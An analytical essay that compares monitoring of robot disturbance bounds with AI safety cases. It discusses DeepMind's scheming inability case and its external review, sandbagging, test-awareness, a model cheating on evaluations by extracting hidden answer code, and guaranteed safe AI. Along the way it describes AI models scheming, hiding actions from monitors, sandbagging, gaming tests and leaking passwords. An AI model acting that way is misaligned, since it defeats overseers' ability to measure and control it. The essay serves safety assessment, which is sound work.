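*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) covers guarantees that depend on several assumptions. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and the method combines these probabilities into a confidence in the whole guarantee. In two case studies, the combined monitors predicted safety violations. The probabilities come from calibration data, so they may be wrong in conditions unlike those in the data.

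### Three conditions for useful detection

A monitor can make up for a bound that is too small only if three conditions hold. Exceeding the bound must produce a residual that the sensors can distinguish from noise. The machine must have time to react before harm occurs. The fallback must work even though the original bound is false.

The braking vehicle from the earlier example fails the first two conditions. The loss of deceleration on the wet road produces no residual until the vehicle brakes, and by then it no longer has room to stop, even if a monitor detects the error instantly. A hard test stop earlier in the journey could have revealed the loss if the road there was equally slippery.

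### A sudden gust

In the earlier example of the robot at the wall, δ = 0.1 m/s, α = 1 per second and the top speed is 0.5 m/s. The main controller keeps driving the robot toward the wall, and in still air the filter holds it 10 centimetres away. Cameras measure the robot's position 50 times a second to within 1 mm.

A gust now pushes the robot towards the wall at 0.4 m/s. The robot moves almost 8 mm before the next reading. The bound allows 2 mm, and the two position errors can account for at most another 2 mm, so one step is enough to show that the bound is wrong. With the filter alone, the robot would reach the wall in 0.29 seconds. If a fallback starts driving it away at full speed within 0.1 seconds, the robot turns back about 6 centimetres from the wall.

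In a 3 m/s gust, the robot would reach the wall in 0.03 seconds. The monitor would still detect after one step that the bound had been exceeded, but the motors couldn't overcome the push.

### A slow drift

Suppose the push grows by only 0.001 m/s every second, perhaps because the floor is slowly tilting. The robot creeps towards the wall as the push increases, and reaches it at almost the same moment as the push reaches 0.1 m/s. A monitor that waits for the push to exceed its bound would therefore give no useful warning.

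An earlier alarm solves this problem. If the fallback takes over when the push reaches 0.08 m/s, the robot is still about 2 centimetres from the wall and has 20 seconds to move away. Smith and Doyle suggested using model invalidation in a similar way to detect faults. Gradual deterioration would appear as a steady rise in the noise or perturbation needed to explain the data, and a sudden failure would appear as a jump.

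A monitor designed to detect sudden changes can miss slow ones. If it compares each reading with the average over the last minute, this drift always appears as a difference of about 0.03 m/s, however large the push becomes.

An engineer who recalculates the bound during a drift would also need to allow for the push growing during the update. In a two-minute update, the push would grow by 0.12 m/s, more than the whole original bound. To set this allowance, the engineer would have to assume a limit on how quickly the push can change.

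### How much monitoring can repair

Monitoring can still improve performance. Suppose the engineer is confident that no push exceeds 0.4 m/s. An ordinary filter with δ = 0.4 m/s would hold the robot 40 centimetres from the wall in still air. The engineer could instead use δ = 0.1 m/s, with a fallback that starts within 0.1 seconds, and move the filter's boundary 3 centimetres out from the wall. The extra distance is needed because a steady push of 0.1 m/s could bring the robot right up to the boundary before a gust begins, and in the worst case the gust would carry it about 3 centimetres further before the fallback took over. In still air, the robot would then stop 13 centimetres from the wall. Pushes only slightly above 0.1 m/s take longer to detect, but they move the robot more slowly.

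The robot can therefore work 27 centimetres closer to the wall, even though the figure of 0.1 m/s is false. But its safety still depends on the limit of 0.4 m/s, and now also on the reaction time. A lasting push of 0.6 m/s would drive it into the wall under either design, because its top speed is 0.5 m/s.

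## Assumptions in AI safety cases that tests cannot confirm

Developers of advanced AI models also depend on assumptions that data can refute but not prove. A test can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but a model that fails the test might succeed with different instructions or better tools. To justify using or releasing a model, some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

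Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Aircraft and car makers also use them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the parts of a safety case with an invented example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that releasing a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A supporting claim is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. The argument divides this period into steps, such as detecting the attack within a day and carrying out an emergency shutdown. The evidence for the shutdown step is a successful test of the procedure.

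This argument also assumes that the steps follow one another without delay and that the test resembles a real emergency. If staff wait four days for a manager's approval between two steps, each step can meet its deadline while the shutdown still comes too late. The 2025 team states such assumptions as separate side-claims so that reviewers know where to look for weaknesses.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, such as a record of an attack that went unnoticed for a week. Others concern the quality of the evidence, such as a shutdown test that nobody documented properly. A defeater can also show that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, the shutdown test may have succeeded even though staff wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure.

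### An inability argument and its premises

In an inability argument, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of causing a certain harm. The developer then doesn't have to show that the model has good intentions. The argument starts from the observation that the model failed a set of tests, and it needs four premises:

1. The tests cover the dangerous tasks.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
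3. The model behaved in the tests as it would in use.
4. Nothing relevant changes after release.

Google DeepMind published an argument of this kind in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. DeepMind tested the model for both abilities and concluded that it lacked them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined the argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

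### Whether the tests cover the dangerous tasks

DeepMind used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers found two of the stealth tests the most informative. One requires the model to carry out a forbidden action and hide the evidence, and the other requires it to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring program doesn't detect it.

The eleven awareness tests provide less evidence than eleven distinct tests would. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it can't finish a task unless it changes a configuration file. The reviewers therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests.

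Suppose, for illustration, that a model without situational awareness fails each test 90 per cent of the time and a model with it fails 30 per cent of the time. Each independent failure then triples the odds that the model lacks awareness. If the odds start even, eleven independent failures would raise them to about 177,000 to 1, but three would raise them to only 27 to 1.

Even these odds hold only if the tests measure awareness. A model might fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. Most of the tests also run in a single session on a Linux computer, so they don't show what a model with a memory could learn about its situation over weeks.

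DeepMind acknowledged that the tests might be too hard or too specific. A broader set of tests would help, but it wouldn't show that the list of dangerous tasks is complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's argument, lists as one defeater the possibility that an AI uses strategies with no human equivalent. Testers can't easily write tasks for strategies that nobody has thought of.

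### Whether the testers drew out the full ability

A failed test shows only that a model didn't do a task with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it had. It might have succeeded with better software around it, or it might have underperformed deliberately (sandbagging). A test score is therefore a lower bound on ability, just as the largest sampled slope is a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. An inability argument, which claims that the model can't do the task, needs an upper bound.

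Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model with this ability is better able to recognise the test and fail on purpose. The reviewers object that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility for Gemini 2.5 Pro but gave no argument for ruling it out. They don't show that the model did fail on purpose.

Testers can also find it hard to interpret the results they have. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

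| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success may overstate that ability, and discarding such attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

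METR nevertheless concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that the developer's scores are sound and that the model didn't depart sharply from the trend.

### Whether the model behaves in use as it does in tests

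A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that it may behave better because it is being watched, or worse because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that in traditional tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends), models showed signs of recognising a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as in production traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates were much closer to those in production. More realistic tests therefore make the third premise more plausible.

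Similar rates don't prove that the premise holds, however. Beam's developer counted how often the model openly stated that it was being tested. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the rate in safety tests was consistent with the normal rate on deployment prompts, apart from tests in which a user tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. The report describes such statements as only a proxy for awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

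A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, examines detection separately from any change in behaviour it causes, and also examines whether models detect tests or only react to their format. According to the paper, safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

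METR is somewhat reassured that Sol's misconduct was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. If less misconduct were visible in a later model, that model might have improved, or it might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks traditional testing before release can't distinguish these possibilities, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

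### Whether anything relevant changes after release

Test results apply to one version of a model, but developers update their models continually. They often apply earlier results to a new version by arguing that it is similar enough. METR made this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain risks, and it judged that the new model involved "no risk-critical changes" to its architecture, training incentives or available actions. METR also measured the new model's time horizon, which provided new evidence in addition to the argument from similarity.

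DeepMind's case extends to "immediate successors" of the tested model within four months. The reviewers object that this limit isn't tied to anything measurable. They add that the developer is trying to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack, such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs. These abilities make a model more useful but also help it deceive.

The system around the model can change too. The reviewers describe a deployed AI system as eleven components, including memory, tools, access permissions and human reviewers. By their account, DeepMind's tests examined only one of these, the language model. An engineer could make the model more dangerous without altering it, by giving it a long-term memory or a privileged account. A developer can repeat the tests after each change to control this risk, but someone first has to recognise that the change matters.

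### The review of DeepMind's safety case

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing one another. They had only limited contact with DeepMind.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and examining safety cases. Users first build a positive case, in which valid steps lead from the evidence to the top claim. They then search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and try to resolve them. Finally, they record any remaining doubts and decide whether the risks are acceptable. They aim for a conclusion so well supported that no credible remaining doubt could change the decision.

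The reviewers first question the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Most of DeepMind's text is about harm through scheming, a narrower subject, and its abstract describes the model only as "almost certainly incapable". The case doesn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The case also covers "internal deployment" but doesn't make clear whether this means within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

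The reviewers also doubt the theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. If the theory is correct, a developer needs to show only that its model lacks one of them. But a model with little situational awareness could receive the information it needs in its instructions, and a model with little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers therefore recommend that DeepMind show that its model lacks both abilities.

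This change wouldn't cover every route to harm that the reviewers describe. In one scenario, a researcher tests a model with a privileged account and an unrestricted internet connection, and the model sends internal passwords to an outside location. The reviewers list stealth and situational awareness as helpful for this but not necessary.

DeepMind justified the high threshold for stealth by comparing AI models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this beyond a short paragraph. As counterexamples, they pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and to a faulty software deployment in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million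 in 45 minutes.

These examples show that a harmful change can pass ordinary checks even when nobody tries to hide it. But both were accidents, so they count more strongly against the broad top claim than against the narrower claim about scheming. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. AI models may also work faster than people can supervise them and produce more than people can check. This objection is more direct, and DeepMind had already acknowledged it in part.

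The reviewers also found that the test results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show the relevant abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks those abilities in deployment.

They then wrote three counter-cases, arguments that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. One is about human oversight. Another is that tests of a product can't replace evidence about the organisation that makes it, such as how it controls changes and whether its safety staff can stop a release.

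The reviewers write that engineers typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the formula used earlier for residuals, showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to represent real use.

These findings support a much narrower conclusion than DeepMind's top claim. The tests give moderate evidence that particular versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reliably perform certain covert or situationally aware actions under test conditions. They don't establish that the model could not cause severe harm within Google. The review doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, and the reviewers state that their counter-cases don't attempt to.

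They also applied a demanding standard. They judged the case as a justification for deployment, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it only as research. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

### Expressing confidence as a number

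A decision-maker may want to know how likely a safety case is to be right. Barrett and colleagues (2025) distinguish the strength of a claim from the confidence it deserves. For example, the claim that a model poses no cyber risk is stronger than the claim that the probability of damage above a stated sum is below a stated limit, but the weaker claim may deserve more confidence.

The team applied two methods from Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a cyber safety case with seven components. To reach 95 per cent confidence in the claim, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. The simpler method adds up the doubts, so seven doubts of 0.7 per cent make 4.9 per cent. This sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even if the components depend on one another. If each of the four premises of an inability argument deserved 95 per cent confidence, the same method would support only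 80 per cent confidence that all four are true.

Several separate arguments for the same claim could raise overall confidence in it, if they don't all fail for the same reason. This is hard to achieve with tests alone, because a model that recognises tests could distort the results of all of them.

It is also unclear where the probabilities for the components should come from. The 2025 team proposes asking several language models to act as experts and combining their estimates, which they argue would be more reproducible than asking people. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong. In an earlier study that the team cites, researchers interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Even the developers of Assurance 2.0 advise using the overall figures only for comparisons, such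 as finding which part of a case most needs better evidence.

### Safety evidence from before release

Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI focus too much on the decision to release a finished model. They say such a case in effect calls a model safe because the developer couldn't find a problem with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduce the risk of harm throughout development, with tests such as those for bird strikes being only one part of that work.

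One proposal is for developers to begin a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They would log each hazard they identify and what they did about it. For the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a developer might change the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further safeguards. A named person or organisation would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

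This approach would help most with the fourth premise. A developer who updates the case after every significant change no longer has to assume that nothing relevant will change. A systematic search for hazards could also show which dangerous tasks the tests don't cover.

It does less for the other two premises. If a developer removes information about weapons from the training data, it has reason to expect the model to know less about them. But the developer still has to test whether the removal worked, and to assume that the testers drew out the model's full ability and that the model behaved normally. The comparison with aircraft engines is also limited, because engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade, while no comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to work poorly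 for such models.

### Whether writing assumptions down makes a case safer

The main defence of safety cases is that other people can challenge an assumption once it is in writing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes this argument for side-claims, and the review of DeepMind's case supports it. The reviewers list about 20 defeaters, roughly half of which DeepMind had already identified. People outside the company could find the others because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

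When developers don't state their assumptions, outsiders have less to examine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 50 per cent on this point. The company's safety policy acknowledges that safety cases require many assumptions but doesn't specify them.

Some critics object that a tidy safety case can make people more confident than the evidence justifies. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that serve only to approve a decision already made. They also report that Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the objection only if developers use safety cases that way.

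DeepMind's case partly supports the objection. According to the reviewers, DeepMind called its defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* cautions that an open defeater isn't evidence that a case will fail, but adds that many of its defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own.

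Someone must also check whether a written assumption is true. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) discloses that Anthropic's models reached the systems of real organisations from tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed the misconfiguration that allowed this.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers state what evidence would overturn their conclusion and what changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate the case. They also recommend giving external reviewers access to the system, or at least to records of its behavior. Reviewers could then test some of the assumptions themselves and tell when a case was no longer valid without repeating the whole review.

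## How far the comparison with AI safety cases holds

Robust barrier guarantees and AI safety cases both hold only under certain conditions, which people set from limited data. Neither conclusion visibly changes when a condition fails. A boat's safety filter can keep finding inputs that satisfy its inequality while a current stronger than the assumed bound carries the boat into the quay. Similarly, a safety case that assumes a model has no access to a company's email reads the same after someone grants that access.

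Anyone deciding how far to trust either guarantee therefore has to ask where its conditions came from, and in that respect the comparison holds. It is less useful for finding remedies, because most methods for dealing with a doubtful disturbance bound rely on a quantity that sensors can measure, and many assumptions in safety cases involve no such quantity.

Barrier guarantees also differ from safety cases in their reasoning. If the bounds are true and the filter enforces its condition, it follows mathematically that the robot stays in the safe set. A safety case can reach a false conclusion from sound evidence, because the link between the evidence and the claim is a human judgment. The reviewers of DeepMind's case, for example, doubted its theory that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.

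### Matching the numbers to the assumptions

| Barrier guarantee | Safety case | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | Limit on how far conditions in use go beyond the tested ones | Close where the developer controls the conditions |
| Lipschitz constant | Inference from tested inputs to untested ones | Same purpose, but no useful number |
| Model-error bound | Claim that the list of threats is complete | Loose |

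An engineer who has tested a drone in winds of up to 10 m/s can forbid flights in stronger winds. A developer can likewise block any tool or account that the tests left out. The comparison is weaker for conditions that nobody controls, such as the skill of people who want to misuse a model. Weather stations record the strongest gusts, but no comparable record exists for the ingenuity of users. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release.

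A Lipschitz constant extends a result from one state to its neighbours, and a safety case needs something similar for prompts. Suppose a tester scores each response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and measures the distance between two prompts by the number of words that differ. If changing one word can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, the Lipschitz constant is 1 per word. A score of 0 on one prompt then guarantees only that a prompt one word away scores at most 1, which is true of every prompt. Testing every prompt is infeasible, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 prompts of 20 words. A better measure of distance might give a useful constant, but someone would have to find that measure and show that the constant holds for untested prompts.

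A model-error bound is less like a list of threats. Whatever pushes a robot off course changes its measured motion, so even a cause that nobody thought of appears in the residual. The monitor on Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor had no model of a fan, but it still reacted to the airflow. A threat missing from a developer's list doesn't show up in the tests for the other threats. When an AI model fails every hacking task, the developer learns nothing about whether it could talk employees into relaxing their oversight.

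### Remedies that carry over badly

A robot's controller can compute a residual 50 times a second, but developers have no similar measurement for checking the assumption that testers drew out an AI model's full ability. If that assumption is false, they find out when somebody gets the model to do more, perhaps months after release.

Some assumptions in safety cases can be checked continually during deployment. A developer could use a simulated deployment to predict how often a model will break a certain rule, then compare that prediction with the rate in real traffic. The difference would work much like a residual, but would cover only misbehaviour that someone can recognise in the records.

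A designer who doubts a disturbance bound can usually enlarge it. The proof then covers more disturbances, and the robot is safer as long as the filter still has a permitted input and the system's errors don't grow with the margin, as they do in the example by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. AI developers can build a margin into some of their thresholds. If they thought a model became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, they could stop at 50. But METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a factor of two could easily be too small. A margin also can't make a list of threats more complete. Developers can instead give the model fewer tools and permissions, which is more like driving a robot slowly than enlarging its disturbance bound.

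A robot may also have a tested fallback, such as braking or climbing. Developers can switch an AI model off or return to an older version. Doing so can stop an agent halfway through a task, but it can't take back instructions the model has already given a user.

### Systems that respond to tests

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in use if it detects that it is being tested. The disturbances acting on a robot, such as wind, don't depend on whether an engineer is measuring them. Some depend on the robot's own commands, as wheel slip does, but the same command on the same floor causes the same slip in a test and in use.

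Suppose a developer runs 4,603 independent tests and sees no harmful behaviour. If the model behaves the same way in the tests as in use, the developer can be 99 per cent confident that it causes harm in at most 0.1 per cent of cases. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 460 tests count and the limit rises to 1 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. To know which limit applies, the developer would have to know how many of the tests the model recognises.

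People can also respond to a system, so the difficulty affects ordinary machines too. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing a test driver to step in. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (The formula used earlier for residuals gives 63 per cent confidence in that limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is three per million miles.) But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold. The same difficulty arises wherever something that affects safety can react to the system or to the test.

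### A proof relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to support their safety claims with mathematical guarantees. They call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper limit on the probability that the system doesn't meet it.

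A robust barrier filter is a small example. Its world model is the dynamics together with the disturbance bound, its specification is that h must never fall below zero, and its proof is the five-step argument in the first section. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, includes control barrier functions among the certificates that can show a system meets its specification.

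One of the more ambitious examples in the 2024 paper is a DNA synthesis service. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and standardised tests at level 2. They consider the guarantee strong only at levels 8 to 10. At level 8 the verifier may still work by searching for failures, but a formula gives how much of the range of possible inputs remains uncovered.

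### How developers could check the world model

The paper ranks world models on a separate scale. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of causal models, and developers test whether it gives enough weight to human-written models, such as those in the scientific literature. At level 3, domain experts fully audit the causal models. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics.

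These checks can expose a bad model, but they don't prove that a model is accurate. Experts may share a mistaken belief. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to observe.

For human behaviour, the paper suggests a method similar to using a disturbance set. The world model defines a class of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof must hold for every behaviour in the class. As with a disturbance set, the guarantee is void if the person does something outside the class.

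Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the chance of error in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe under the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a household robot makes one decision a second for eight hours, or 28,800 decisions. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of safety over those eight hours, ε must be at most about one in 2.9 million. Showing this by testing, with 99 per cent confidence, would take about 13 million independent steps without a model error, or five months of continuous running under the conditions of use. The formula accounts for a known error rate, but ε has to be established separately.

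The paper adds a runtime monitor, which checks observations against the world model, and a backup system that can take over safely. It also suggests verifying behaviour only for a limited period, after which the system shuts down unless it passes verification again. A shorter period helps by making n smaller.

### The older argument about proofs and models

Computer scientists argued about the limits of such proofs long before modern AI. In 1960, an American missile-warning system mistook radar echoes from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks what a proof of that system's correctness would have been worth. Designers first model the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program fits the model, but if the model leaves out the moon, a system with a valid proof can still raise a false alarm.

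Smith concluded that people could not feel safer even if all such systems had proofs. Ladkin, in a discussion of the paper, calls this conclusion drastic. Smith's premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make proofs worthless. The barrier theorem lets an engineer check a handful of assumptions instead of infinitely many trajectories. The disturbance bound is the most doubtful of these assumptions, so the engineer can concentrate on whether the wind stays within it.

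The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). In a later summary, Fetzer (1990) writes that formal checks alone may be enough for a computer game but not for a radiation therapy machine, because nobody can know how a system will perform without testing it. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published the 1988 article, replies that Fetzer misstates the aim of program verification, which was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee.

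In *Program and Code*, Hähnle answers the claim that verification is impossible by separating two senses of "program": a mathematical object with an exact meaning, which a proof can cover completely, and the code that runs on a physical device and produces signals. On this view, a proof of correctness is possible, but whether the device behaves like the mathematical object is a separate question.

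Fetzer insists on testing dangerous systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone isn't enough. These positions are compatible, because a proof can show that the conclusion follows from the model, but only observation can show whether the model matches the world.

### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, applies a version of Smith's argument to guaranteed safe AI in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because developers must still convince others that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why.

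Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it is also the main defence of written safety cases. But the beliefs a proof needs may still be harder to justify than those behind a more modest claim.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the result of only one plan, while the verifier's model must be right about every output it approves.

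*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), also by Nora Ammann, argues that a world model needs to be sound but not exact. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. Engineers use disturbance bounds in the same way. In a comment on the post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that anyone could find sound bounds narrow enough to be useful. The same dispute arises over any safety margin, which must be large enough to cover the real disturbances but small enough that the machine can still do its job. Engineers can often find such a margin for wind on a drone. Another commenter asked how anyone would find such bounds for human psychology, and the post itself describes the approach as unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain.

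DNA synthesis is a harder case. Hatfield-Dodds says in his talk that proving a sequence safe for humans would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replies that one could show a virus can't infect people by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that none lets the virus in, without simulating a human body. The check is conservative, since it would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it needs a reliable model of how the proteins interact, and it covers only infection, while the specification in the 2024 paper also mentions toxic chemicals.

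Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, gives a simpler answer in the comments. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This is far easier to prove because the board, rather than the machine, decides what is harmful. Safety then depends on the assumption that the board's judgement is right.

Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that narrow applications, such as secure software for critical infrastructure, would limit the damage that a dangerous AI system or a malicious person could do. That is a real benefit, but it is different from a guarantee about the AI system itself.

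He also writes that monitoring a system while it runs is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. The barrier results help to answer this point. Monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were unconditional, but when it is conditional, a monitor can check whether the condition still holds. For a robot with a doubtful disturbance bound, the monitor checks whether disturbances stay within that bound.

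### The research programme in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, funds the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led and Ammann now directs. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before they took effect. Successful demonstrations would build support for requiring such checks.

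In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to pay a team to develop specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected. He saw less value in funding specialised ones because many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. Ammann reports that the £18 million for this work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. By May 2026, she also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely.

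The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as one target, to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight projects, with £22 million of funding, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

This choice has good precedent. In an earlier American programme, software components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The gap between what a proof describes and the real system is also smallest for software, because engineers can read a program's text in full, which they can't do with the wind or a human body. Dalrymple gave different reasons: he wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology. Ammann's plan still includes physical systems such as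 energy and transport as the tools improve.

Her plan also addresses two problems that critics raise. First, people who receive a proof need a reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. Second, as AI systems do more of the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people will have to examine those specs and assumptions carefully. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
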